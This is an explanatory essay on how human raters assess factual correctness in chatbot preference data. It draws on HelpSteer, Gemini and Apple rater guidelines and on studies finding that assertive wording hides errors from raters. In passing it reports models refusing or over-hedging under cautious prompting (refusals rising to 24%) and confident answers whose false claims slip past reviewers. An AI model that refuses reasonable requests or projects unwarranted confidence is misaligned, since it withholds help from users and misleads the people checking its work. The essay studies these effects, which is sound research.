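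The correctness scale now ran from 1 to 5, and there was no longer an option for unsure raters. Overall helpfulness became the main consideration in comparisons, followed by correctness. Raters were to weigh how much an error mattered instead of counting errors. In NVIDIA's example, someone asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The first answer is better because the user asked who won.

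This is sensible, but a rater can weigh only the errors they know about. The rule also makes it matter less if a rater overlooks a wrong date that the user didn't ask for, but nobody outside the conversation can be sure which details the user will rely on.

### How far raters agree about correctness

NVIDIA measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic-weighted kappa. It compares the average squared gap between two raters' scores with the gap we would expect by chance:

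κ = 1 − (observed squared gap) / (squared gap expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the gaps between ratings are squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| HelpSteer2 score | At first | After changes to guidelines and quality checks | In the final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
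| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Raters agreed slightly more about correctness than about helpfulness, and far more than about coherence. Agreement on coherence was lower partly because nearly all the answers were coherent, and kappa tends to be low when most items deserve the same score. But people can evidently rate correctness with some consistency.

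The improvement has several causes. NVIDIA clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, and its vendor reviewed every annotation at least twice. The vendor also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with the others. When three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, the team brought in two more and kept the three sets of scores that agreed most closely. In all, the vendor and the researchers threw out about half the annotations.

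Keeping only the three scores that agree best may sometimes have removed the scores of raters who were right. Suppose three raters score an answer that contains an invented date. Two miss it and give a helpfulness score of 4, and the third finds it and gives 1. Two more raters then give 4 and 1. The three 4s agree best, so the published data show an excellent answer on which all the raters agreed.

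Filtering out raters who disagree with others can't separate careless raters from thorough ones, though most outliers are probably careless and reviewers may have kept some of the thorough ones. When Anthropic had raters review each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to compare. This kind of filtering could therefore exclude raters who take on claims that are hard to check.

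Filtering alone can greatly raise measured agreement in preference data. Wang and colleagues started with a kappa of 0.489. They raised it to 0.843 by keeping the three closest judgments for each comparison and dropping the comparisons where even those were far apart, with no rater revising a judgment. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 also comes from filtered data. Its science and general comparisons scored almost the same (0.894 and 0.896), but this is weak evidence about whether specialists agree more than other people, because NVIDIA had already removed the worst disagreements from both.

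In HelpSteer2, correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, which means the two scores share about 89% of their variation. In the first HelpSteer dataset, the correlation was 0.853. Verbosity had almost no relationship with helpfulness (0.060). Wang and colleagues suggest that once every answer reads well, helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy.

That may be right, but there are two other possible explanations for the high correlation. The correctness score also covers completeness, so an answer that leaves out half of what the user wanted is by definition both less "correct" and less helpful. Raters who can't check an answer may also infer its accuracy from how helpful it seems. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to score completeness separately and test the correctness scores on answers whose accuracy was already known.

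Raters' explanations don't settle whether an assertive tone influenced their ratings. NVIDIA had an AI model classify the explanations in its first preference release. About 61% discussed correctness, and only 0.3% discussed how authoritative or assertive an answer was. The researchers take the rarity of comments on style as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But a rater who found the more assertive answer more convincing would probably write that it was more accurate.

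NVIDIA also trained the same Llama 3 model on four open datasets and tested how often each reward model gave the better of two answers a higher score. The version trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8%, ahead of OpenAssistant's 79.1% and Anthropic's 73.9%. The first HelpSteer dataset came last with 66.1%. It too had a separate correctness score, but only one person rated each answer. The datasets differ in many other ways, and NVIDIA was testing its own product, but a correctness scale seems to be of little use if its scores are noisy.

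### An obscure date under each set of rules

Suppose a user asks when the lifeboat station in a small fishing village closed. Answer A says it closed on 14 October 1923, after a storm damaged its last boat. Answer B says it doesn't know and suggests asking the county archive. The rater searches for a few minutes and confirms that the station existed, but finds nothing about when it closed.

| Rules | What the rater can do | Likely result for answer A |
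|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, basic instructions | Choose the more helpful and honest answer | Wins, unless the rater suspects an invention |
| Anthropic, longer instructions | Distrust specific claims and reward humility | May well lose |
| Hugging Face | Choose the personally more useful answer, or skip | Wins, or no rating |
| OpenAssistant, rating quality | Skip | No rating |
| OpenAssistant, ranking | Put A above B if A is probably right | Wins if it seems believable |
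| HelpSteer2, correctness score | Score A and tick "Not confident/Unsure" | Anything up to 4 |
| HelpSteer2, comparison | Search, then choose one | Probably wins |
| HelpSteer3 | Search free public sources, then score and choose | Up to 5, and probably wins |
| Chatbot Arena | Vote for either, "tie" or "both are bad" | Wins or ties |

NVIDIA's rules are the most detailed, yet answer B does badly under them. It gets a low score for "correctness" because it leaves out the date the user wanted, even though it contains no false statements. The HelpSteer2 guidelines do say that an answer declining for lack of internet access should beat one that makes up facts, but the rater can apply this rule only after finding out that the date is made up.

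The rule about questions with no definitive answer doesn't help much either. The station closed on a particular day, and the archive may have a record of it. The rater can't tell whether the question is unanswerable or the search was too short.

The choice of rules matters most when raters can't find a source. If the rater had found a newspaper report giving 1921, most of these differences would disappear. Answer A would rank below B in OpenAssistant and lose most of its correctness points under NVIDIA's rules. Even Hugging Face's raters would presumably find a wrong date less useful.

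The result would also change if the user had asked why the station closed. The date would then be a minor detail, and under HelpSteer3's rules an undetected error in it would matter less than the explanation about the storm, which the rater might not be able to check either.

### What skip rules do to the remaining data

Skip rules matter most on subjects that few raters know. As an invented example, suppose 700 of 1,000 comparisons are on familiar subjects and 300 are on difficult ones. On familiar subjects, raters pick the better answer 95% of the time. On difficult ones, only 30% of raters know enough to pick the better answer, and the rest go by style and pick it 40% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of the raters who don't know enough skip.

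| | Nobody skips | Most unsure raters skip |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult comparisons in the data | 300 | 132 |
| Share of the whole dataset | 30% | 16% |
| Correct choices among them | 57% | 78% |
| Correct choices minus wrong ones | 39 | 73 |

The developer loses more than half of the difficult comparisons, but correct choices outnumber wrong ones by 73 instead of 39, so the reward model gets a stronger training signal in favor of correct answers.

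Skipping works less well if raters don't realise what they don't know. The 42 uninformed judgments remaining in this example account for most of the errors, and they come from people who felt able to answer. A skip rule also can't help with claims that no rater can check. If everybody skips answers about closed lifeboat stations, the dataset will contain none. The AI model will still write such answers during training, and the reward model will have to score them using what it learned from easier questions, where the confident and specific answer was usually right.

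Some skip rules remove whole subjects. HelpSteer3's raters had to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and any question that needed information from after July 2024. NVIDIA gives no reason for the advice rule, though a company might reasonably not want ordinary raters to decide which medical advice is best. Because of it, a reward model trained only on this dataset gets almost no direct feedback on advice in the areas where a false claim could do the most damage.

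Researchers can get much the same effect without telling raters to skip. Anthropic's longer instructions told raters to press a button near the middle of the scale if two responses were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Anthropic then left the weakest preferences out of its dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA dropped the 10% of comparisons with the widest disagreement, and another 22% where the average preference rounded to zero. The remaining comparisons are mostly ones where raters felt sure or agreed with each other.

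On Hugging Face's eight-point scale, raters record ties as slight preferences (4 or 5), so ties look the same as real slight preferences unless someone filters them out.

A skipped item could be informative if the dataset recorded why the rater skipped it. NVIDIA reports that fewer than 10% of its first preference comparisons had under three usable judgments, because raters either skipped tasks they couldn't rate effectively or declared both answers invalid. We can't tell from this combined figure how often the reason was a claim the rater couldn't check. If NVIDIA had counted those cases separately by subject, it would have had a list of the topics that needed specialists.

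## Bard and Gemini contractors: time limits and the end of skipping

NVIDIA and OpenAssistant published their rules for raters, and Google publishes its search guidelines, but Google's instructions for raters of its chatbot (Bard, renamed Gemini in 2024) became public through leaks and workers' accounts. Journalists quoted a few sentences from much longer documents, so some rules may have had unreported exceptions. But the reports do cover details that published guidelines mostly omit, such as how many minutes raters had and what happened to those who declined a task.

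### Instructions for Bard raters

Alba (2023), *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, is a Bloomberg report that draws on interviews with six of Google's contract workers and on instructions that workers provided. The raters worked for outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, and some earned as little as $14 an hour. They used six-point guidelines to judge how helpful an answer was, with criteria that included how specific, up to date and coherent it was.

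Raters also had to make sure an answer didn't contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". Google told them to base this on "your current knowledge or quick web search", and said they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness.

Some tasks focused more on evidence. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes one in which raters received a question, the chatbot's answer, and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned them that the text might often misrepresent the evidence or go beyond it. As in WebGPT, the question is whether the sources support the text, which raters can often judge without knowing the subject.

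One sample answer, to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?", dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, though it came out in 1988. In its explanation for raters, Google called the date "verifiably incorrect" but minor in an answer to that question. That is reasonable for a single answer, but it gives a rater with only a few minutes little reason to check dates, because finding a wrong one would barely change the score. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, told Alba that this could worsen the problem of such tools appearing to give correct details when they aren't.

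Another of Google's examples involved evidence that a rater could use to work out the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The workers told Alba that they judged answers on subjects from drug doses to state laws without having specific expertise in them.

Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. This may well be true, since raters had different tasks. But the workers said they didn't know where their feedback went, so they would have struggled to tell which of their scores Google would treat as evidence that an answer was correct.

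### Three minutes to check an answer

Some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes. The graduate students who fact-checked Chatbot Arena answers took three to five minutes per comparison, so three minutes may be enough for an easy question. But WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes on average, even though they were given the evidence.

In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse*, Stackhouse (2023), who had been a Google rater for ten years and belonged to the Alphabet workers' union, also said that verifying a task's accuracy took ten minutes, and that raters often had two or three. At Stackhouse's wage of $14.50 an hour, a ten-minute rating costs $2.42 and a three-minute one $0.73, so proper checking would have more than tripled the wage bill for each rating.

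According to Stackhouse, raters could "release" a task that allowed too little time. But an automated system could lock the accounts of raters who released too many tasks or took too long, and a locked-out rater could go days or weeks without paid work. Stackhouse said most raters just rated as accurately as they could in the time they had.

Google disputed that an automatic system flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Stackhouse was campaigning for better conditions and had been fired and reinstated that summer, so the account isn't neutral. If it is right, though, a skip rule is weak evidence of how often raters skip, because a rater who gets several uncheckable answers in a row has a good reason to start guessing.

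### The rule Google removed

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the instructions for Gemini raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions. Under the old rule, raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for a prompt were to skip it. The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field.

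According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, raters could still skip in two cases: when something essential was missing, such as the full prompt or answer, and when the material was harmful and rating it required a special consent form. Neither exception lets raters skip an answer because they can't judge it.

One contractor, who had thought the point of skipping "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better", objected internally. This assumes that skipped prompts went to raters who knew more. If they returned to a shared queue, each would have stayed there until a rater who knew the subject, or wrongly believed they did, took it.

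Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic's "super raters" usually had master's or doctoral degrees. They earned $20 an hour or more, while generalists started at $16, but both groups did the same kind of work. A doctorate in history doesn't help much with a question about heart rhythm, so skipping would have improved accuracy only if someone had matched prompts to raters with the relevant expertise.

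Mercor's sample guidelines avoid much of this problem by having raters write their own prompts in their area of expertise. This is a good way to build a training set, but it is less useful for testing how a chatbot handles real users' questions, which aren't limited to subjects the rater knows.

### Google's reply

Google's spokesperson Shira McNamara answered that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). She said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but together help Google measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson also told Engadget that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

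The point about style is fair, since someone with no medical training can see that an answer repeats itself or ignores half the question. If the answer is for patients, that person may be a better judge of its clarity than a cardiologist, who already knows the terms.

The statement about algorithms is less reassuring, because "directly" does not rule out indirect effects. Even in RLHF, ratings affect a model only indirectly, and, as with search, ratings that Google used only to compare versions of Gemini could still influence which one it released. In 2023, Google told Alba that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", but also said it collected them on a sliding scale to get more precise feedback for improving those models. Google makes a similar statement about search, but *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes raters' scores as data for both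 testing and training the rankings.

Google also pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week. It tests whether a model's answers accurately reflect the supplied text and are detailed enough to be useful. The benchmark could catch a bad summary of a cardiology paper, but not a false claim in an answer to someone who supplied no paper.

### A cardiology answer under the old and new rules

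Techzine illustrates the old rule with a rater who has no scientific background and skips a niche cardiology question. In an invented example of such a question, a user with Wolff–Parkinson–White syndrome (an extra electrical pathway in the heart) asks whether they can take verapamil for an episode of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat).

Answer A says yes, because verapamil slows the heart, and explains this in short, tidy paragraphs. Answer B says in one dense block of text that they shouldn't take it and need urgent care. Answer B is right, because verapamil, though a common treatment for atrial fibrillation, can make the heart beat dangerously fast in someone with this syndrome. A rater who searches for the drug and atrial fibrillation will find many pages recommending it, and may not realise that the syndrome changes the answer.

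Under the old rule, the rater skips the task and adds nothing to the dataset. The dataset gets a reliable rating if a cardiologist picks up the task later, but if nobody does, Google learns nothing about how Gemini handles this question.

Under the new rule, the rater judges the writing and adds a note. The effect on the data depends on the rating form. If the form scores style and accuracy separately and lets raters leave accuracy blank, the dataset gains a fair judgment of the style without a false judgment of the medical claims. But if the form also requires an overall score, the rater has to give one without knowing whether those claims are accurate.

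To see how much this can matter, take an overall score S that combines accuracy T and style Y, each from 1 to 5:

S = 0.6T + 0.4Y

The weights and scores here are invented. If the rater can't judge accuracy and goes by style alone, S is simply equal to Y.

| | Accuracy | Style | Overall score from a rater who knows cardiology | Overall score from a rater who judges only style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
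| Answer A (wrong) | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Answer B (right) | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |

The first rater puts B ahead by 1.6 points, and the second puts A ahead by 2. If a share m of raters judge only style, A has the higher average when 2m > 1.6(1 − m), or when m is above about 44%. Among general raters given a question like this, the share would probably be much higher. Under the old rule, a single rater who knew the subject would have put B ahead if everyone else had skipped.

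### Whether the note can be used

The note could fix most of this. Google could discard the accuracy and overall scores from any rating with a note and keep the style scores. It would have nearly everything the old rule provided, plus extra feedback on style and a list of questions to send to specialists. A language model could sort the notes in bulk, even if raters write them in their own words. In principle, this makes the new rule better than the old one.

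Somebody has to store the note with the rating and act on it before using the scores. Google didn't explain in either reply what it does with the notes. Bard's raters had a comments box on each task, which they described as their only way to communicate with Google. A company can collect this kind of information without using it. NVIDIA, for example, asked HelpSteer2's raters how confident they were, then trained reward models without using their answers.

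A note about the whole subject also doesn't identify the doubtful claim. In the verapamil example, a note that the rater couldn't confirm the drug was safe with this syndrome would be far more useful. A rater who thinks the answer makes sense may write no note at all. The old rule had the same weakness, since people skip only when they realise a question is beyond them.

A company has good reasons to limit skipping. If raters skip every hard prompt, it never learns whether the answers were readable or whether the model refused a harmless request. Raters with a time limit also have a motive to call any long prompt specialised, and the company can't easily tell who is doing this. These reasons justify asking non-specialists to score clarity and format, but not to give an overall score or a preference. If the form has room for only one judgment, the old rule seems clearly better for questions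 where the facts matter most.

### Later reports from GlobalLogic

Raters who can't look something up can sometimes ask a colleague. At GlobalLogic this became harder in early 2025. Fraizer reports that the company banned its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members used them to share a survey about pay and conditions. Later, it forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions, although it expected them to be accurate 97% of the time.

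A 97% target is hard to meet for anyone who has to guess. A worker who is right about everything they know and guesses the rest with even odds reaches it only if they guess on no more than 6% of the items. The reported target was for content moderators, whose work may differ considerably from judging medical answers, but a similar target would give any rater a strong reason to guess what a reviewer would say. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said Hitachi was responsible for employment conditions.

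The consent forms may not have given raters much choice either. Rachael Sawyer, who worked on filtering hateful and violent content, told Fraizer about receiving a waiver that acknowledged the risk to mental health. Sawyer refused to sign it, and GlobalLogic seems not to have insisted, but the working conditions stayed the same.

Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes generalist raters receiving increasingly complex tasks, often without a raise. GlobalLogic first paid its super raters 28 to 32 dollars an hour, and later hired others through outside firms for 18 to 22. The article also repeats an allegation against GlobalLogic that its raters were being used to train a Google AI system that could eventually replace them. Such a system would learn from the ratings of people who couldn't skip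 tasks, and would need their notes to identify which ratings were unreliable.

OpenAI has similar workers, called AI trainers, and some of them cheated by using AI, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026), which draws on a 404 Media report. A rater with three minutes and a question about verapamil could easily be tempted to ask another chatbot. If that chatbot made the same mistake as answer A, its error would enter the data as a human judgment.

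### Apple's stricter rule

Apple's instructions for rating digital assistants also leaked. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a confidential 170-page version dated January 27, 2025. A September 2024 version was already on the open web, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) found no huge changes between the two.

Under Apple's rules, a claim that raters can't verify through a search or common sources doesn't count as truthful. This is stricter than Google's standard for search raters, who treat a claim as unsubstantiated only if it seems "wildly improbable". If Apple's raters search for the closing date of the village lifeboat station and find nothing, they should mark an answer's exact date as untruthful, however believable it sounds. An answer of "I don't know" contains nothing false and could win the comparison,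 since Apple ranks truthful and safe answers above more eloquent ones. But it would still score badly for satisfaction, because it doesn't give the user the date.

Apple's software also enforces part of the rule. Raters score each answer as truthful, partially truthful or not truthful, and the tool won't accept the top satisfaction score for an answer they haven't marked as truthful, even if it is well formatted.

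This protects against invented facts better than anything in the reported Gemini instructions, but raters will also mark down true claims that are hard to find, and will do so more often when they have less time to search. The rule may not catch answer A about verapamil either. A rater who searches for the drug and atrial fibrillation will find reputable pages that seem to verify the answer, because the claim is true for most patients, though not for the one who asked.

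## Experiments on confident wording and the errors raters miss

Apple's rule keeps invented facts out of the data only if raters notice them. Confident wording could make raters like a false answer more, or make them look less carefully for its errors. In the second case, telling them to put accuracy first won't help much.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for both effects in two experiments with paid raters. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose Command models were among those tested.

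### What an overall score leaves out

For the first experiment, the researchers collected 900 answers to requests to summarise a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. Four models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of raters checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition, or refusing a reasonable request. A separate group scored the answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

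The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it far less, as did inconsistencies, where an answer misrepresented something in the request.

This could mean that the raters who gave overall scores cared little about accuracy, or that they cared but missed the errors. Mistakes in the factual-error labels would also make factual errors seem to matter less than they did, and these labels were less reliable than the others. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which take more work to find.

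As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different request. The instructions told raters to judge accuracy regardless of the request, so an accurate description of a kettle should count as accurate even if the user asked about a toaster. Raters still marked these mismatched answers as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people's first impression of an answer influences how they judge each error. A good first impression would presumably make raters less likely to mark errors.

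### Making answers sound more or less certain

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style. In one condition, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. In three others, they asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" reply, simple language, or complex language. A baseline had no extra instruction. The models produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of raters looked for errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

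A model that tries to sound certain may also make more mistakes, so the researchers needed to estimate the true error rates. They labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
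| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

By the researchers' count, the assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones. Raters reported them less than a third as often. Complex language made little difference to what raters reported. The researchers also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

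These figures probably make individual raters look worse than they were. In the first experiment, four raters judged each answer and the researchers took the majority verdict, counting a tie as half an error. The second experiment used a similar method. An error that only one rater in four noticed therefore disappeared from the results. If each rater independently spots an error with probability p, and nobody raises a false alarm, the share of errors that survives is

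p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + ½ × 6p²(1 − p)² = p²(3 − 2p)

For assertive answers, the raters' figure is 9% of the researchers' (2.2 out of 24.6), which gives a p of about 0.18. For cautious answers it is 57%, which gives a p of about 0.55. On these assumptions, a single rater would spot more than half of the errors in cautious answers but fewer than one in five in assertive ones.

The researchers also knew what they were testing when they labeled the answers, and they concede that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Their sample was small, with 300 examples spread over five styles, or about 60 each. The percentages fit 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. With so few answers, chance could explain why the assertive ones contained more errors, but it is much less likely to explain why raters found so few of those errors.

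Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had one of 0.53. The researchers couldn't tell whether raters liked answers because they were assertive or found them assertive because they were good. The rating form labelled assertiveness "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. This makes the question harder to settle, because a clear, correct explanation is persuasive even in a mild tone.

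The cautious instruction could also make an answer worse in ways unrelated to tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's larger model answered that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead, which any sensible rater would mark down. Across all the models, the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

The study also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's larger model at the same level of quality. The models differ in size and in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence of how training affects ratings. All of them date from 2023 or earlier.

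### What a checklist changed

The raters who looked for errors gave each answer an overall score after going through the checklist. For almost every kind of error, the link between the error and a low score was stronger among these raters than among those who had used their own criteria. The researchers call this a priming effect. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing whether guidelines change ratings.

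The checklist may have changed which model scored higher. In the first experiment, raters using their own criteria put the model Falcon 40B slightly ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. Raters with the checklist put MPT ahead, by 3.77 to 3.66, and marked 8.1% of Falcon's answers as inconsistent with the request, against 3.1% of MPT's. The gaps in overall scores are small enough to be noise, but the ranking changed as we would expect if the checklist made raters care more about inconsistencies.

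The stronger link could also arise because the same people in the checklist group supplied both the error labels and the scores. A rater who dislikes an answer may tick more errors and also give it a lower score, regardless of the instructions, and the misplaced answers suggest that raters do this. A better test would compare both groups' scores with error labels from other people.

The checklist also didn't enable raters to find the errors. Raters were told in it to "use Wikipedia or Google" to check facts, yet they reported factual errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour. If that median held for the error task, a typical rater spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, about as long as Bard's raters had for their shortest tasks.

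### How preference data treat hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters reward confident wording by comparing chosen and rejected texts in four datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model, including Anthropic's and the WebGPT comparisons. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so raters slightly disfavoured them. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "maybe", appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged text lost to both confident and plain text.

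People may rely on a plainly stated answer as readily as on one that expresses certainty. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began with an expression of certainty and nearly 90% of those that began plainly, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

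Zhou and colleagues describe the pattern in the datasets as a human bias against uncertainty. It may be partly that, but hedges can also be informative. When the team put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, answers with an expression of certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Suppose a rater knows nothing about the subject and always picks the confident answer over the hedged one. In pairs where exactly one answer is right, the rater picks it with probability

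(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.47 × 0.32) ≈ 0.71

if the two answers are independent. The researchers didn't check whether the hedged texts in the preference datasets were less accurate, so we can't tell how much of the preference was a mistake.

The preference also isn't fixed. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to reward humility, and that model hedged too much.

The reward model penalized hedging much more than the datasets would suggest. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the usual formula for converting a score gap into a probability, the plain opening would beat the hedged one σ(5.89) = 99.7% of the time. But the model was scoring fragments, not complete answers, so its scores for normal text may differ less.

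People can learn to use hedges well if they find out whether the answers were right. Zhou and colleagues had new participants play 50 rounds of the capitals game with feedback after each one. When the AI sounded certain only about correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds and made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the AI was well calibrated by then. Participants who instead saw five unnecessary hedges made the right decision in 98% of the later rounds. Raters in an ordinary preference comparison get no feedback of this kind, so they have little chance to learn how far to trust a model's tone.

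### Programmers who could test the answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with accepted human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Participants could check the answers by searching the web, reading documentation and running code, but they couldn't look up the original page or ask ChatGPT.

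Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. All of them ran code from at least one answer. They still failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers as incorrect.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's, it was wrong in 77% of cases. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong, so choosing among its answers at random would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time. With so few participants, the difference between 63% and 77% could be chance. But if the errors had put people off, wrong answers should have made up less than 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred.

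Seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, though Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. Participants often missed errors when checking an answer meant running code or reading long documentation.

In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers preferred ChatGPT in 203 of 300 ratings, the opposite of the majority preference in the smaller study. Their preferences were only weakly related to whether they judged ChatGPT's answers correct (a coefficient of 0.26). Both studies used GPT-3.5, so their error rates are out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes in answers like these, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

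### A cleaner test of tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, changed an answer's tone without rewriting the rest of it. They recruited 800 people, and each read one AI-written explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while the researchers had altered others to include a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step. They then made each explanation sound hedged or confident by adding or swapping words such as "might" and "definitely", or left its wording neutral.

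Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. In this experiment, confident wording made people less likely to report errors, but tone had no significant effect on how far they agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted it. The first result supports the main finding of Hosking and colleagues. The second gives a reason to doubt that tone alone explains the correlation of 0.68 they found between assertiveness and quality.

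The percentages seem to include errors reported in the sound explanations, which happened 15.5% of the time. The three rates average 46%, close to the average for all the explanations (48%) and well below the average for the flawed ones (58%). Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

Whether participants reported a problem depended more on the kind of error than on the tone. They reported one in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. The wrong answer about verapamil has this last kind of error, because it leaves out the patient's syndrome.

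The explanations came from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, and concerned moral questions on which people can reasonably disagree. The experiment is therefore better evidence about readers than about current models. Readers change more slowly than models, and there is no obvious reason why the word "definitely" would have stopped influencing them.

### Length and formatting in newer ratings

*What Wins a Vote?* provides evidence on length and formatting from recent models. Its French votes run to July 2026 and include models such as GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When all the measured features were analyzed together, an answer one standard deviation ahead in bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, each of these advantages raises one answer's chance of winning from 50% to between 52% and 54%.

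The figure for bold text was 16% among people who voted after a single question and 3% among those who asked at least one more question before voting. Users decide whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that a longer conversation makes people less easily impressed. A simpler analysis by subject, which considered only formatting, found a stronger link with bold text for health (36%) and law (44%) than for education (15%). Many voters would struggle to check an answer about health or law, but the researchers caution against reading much into the ranking of the subjects.

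In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer usually won. When the analysis included length, lists and bold text, the coefficients for lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) were larger than the one for length (0.17).

In a controlled experiment, people didn't favour length for its own sake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version was wordier, vaguer or fuller of jargon but otherwise roughly the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the five features tested correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (0.36). People who vote for long answers on public websites may therefore be responding to what the extra words contain.

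Length can still mislead raters when the worse answer is the longer one. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers deliberately varied the quality of texts, and annotators identified the better text more reliably by comparing two texts than by scoring them against a rubric. The researchers then rewrote the worse text in 300 pairs so that the shorter text became the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' original advantage over guessing was associated with length. For example, if annotators had picked the better text 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance would have been associated with length. Perhaps people recognise obvious padding but give credit for extra material that looks substantial.

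The effect of length depends on the task. In Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.156 for questions that asked for a simple fact, less than half that for all questions. The effect also seems weaker among some specialists. *SciArena* (2025), in which researchers compare answers about scientific literature, reports a coefficient of 0.141, against 0.25 for Chatbot Arena. SciArena's voters also preferred citations that supported the claims, which Search Arena's voters did not. But in the smaller set of comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, made by raters with doctoral-level training, greater length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points.

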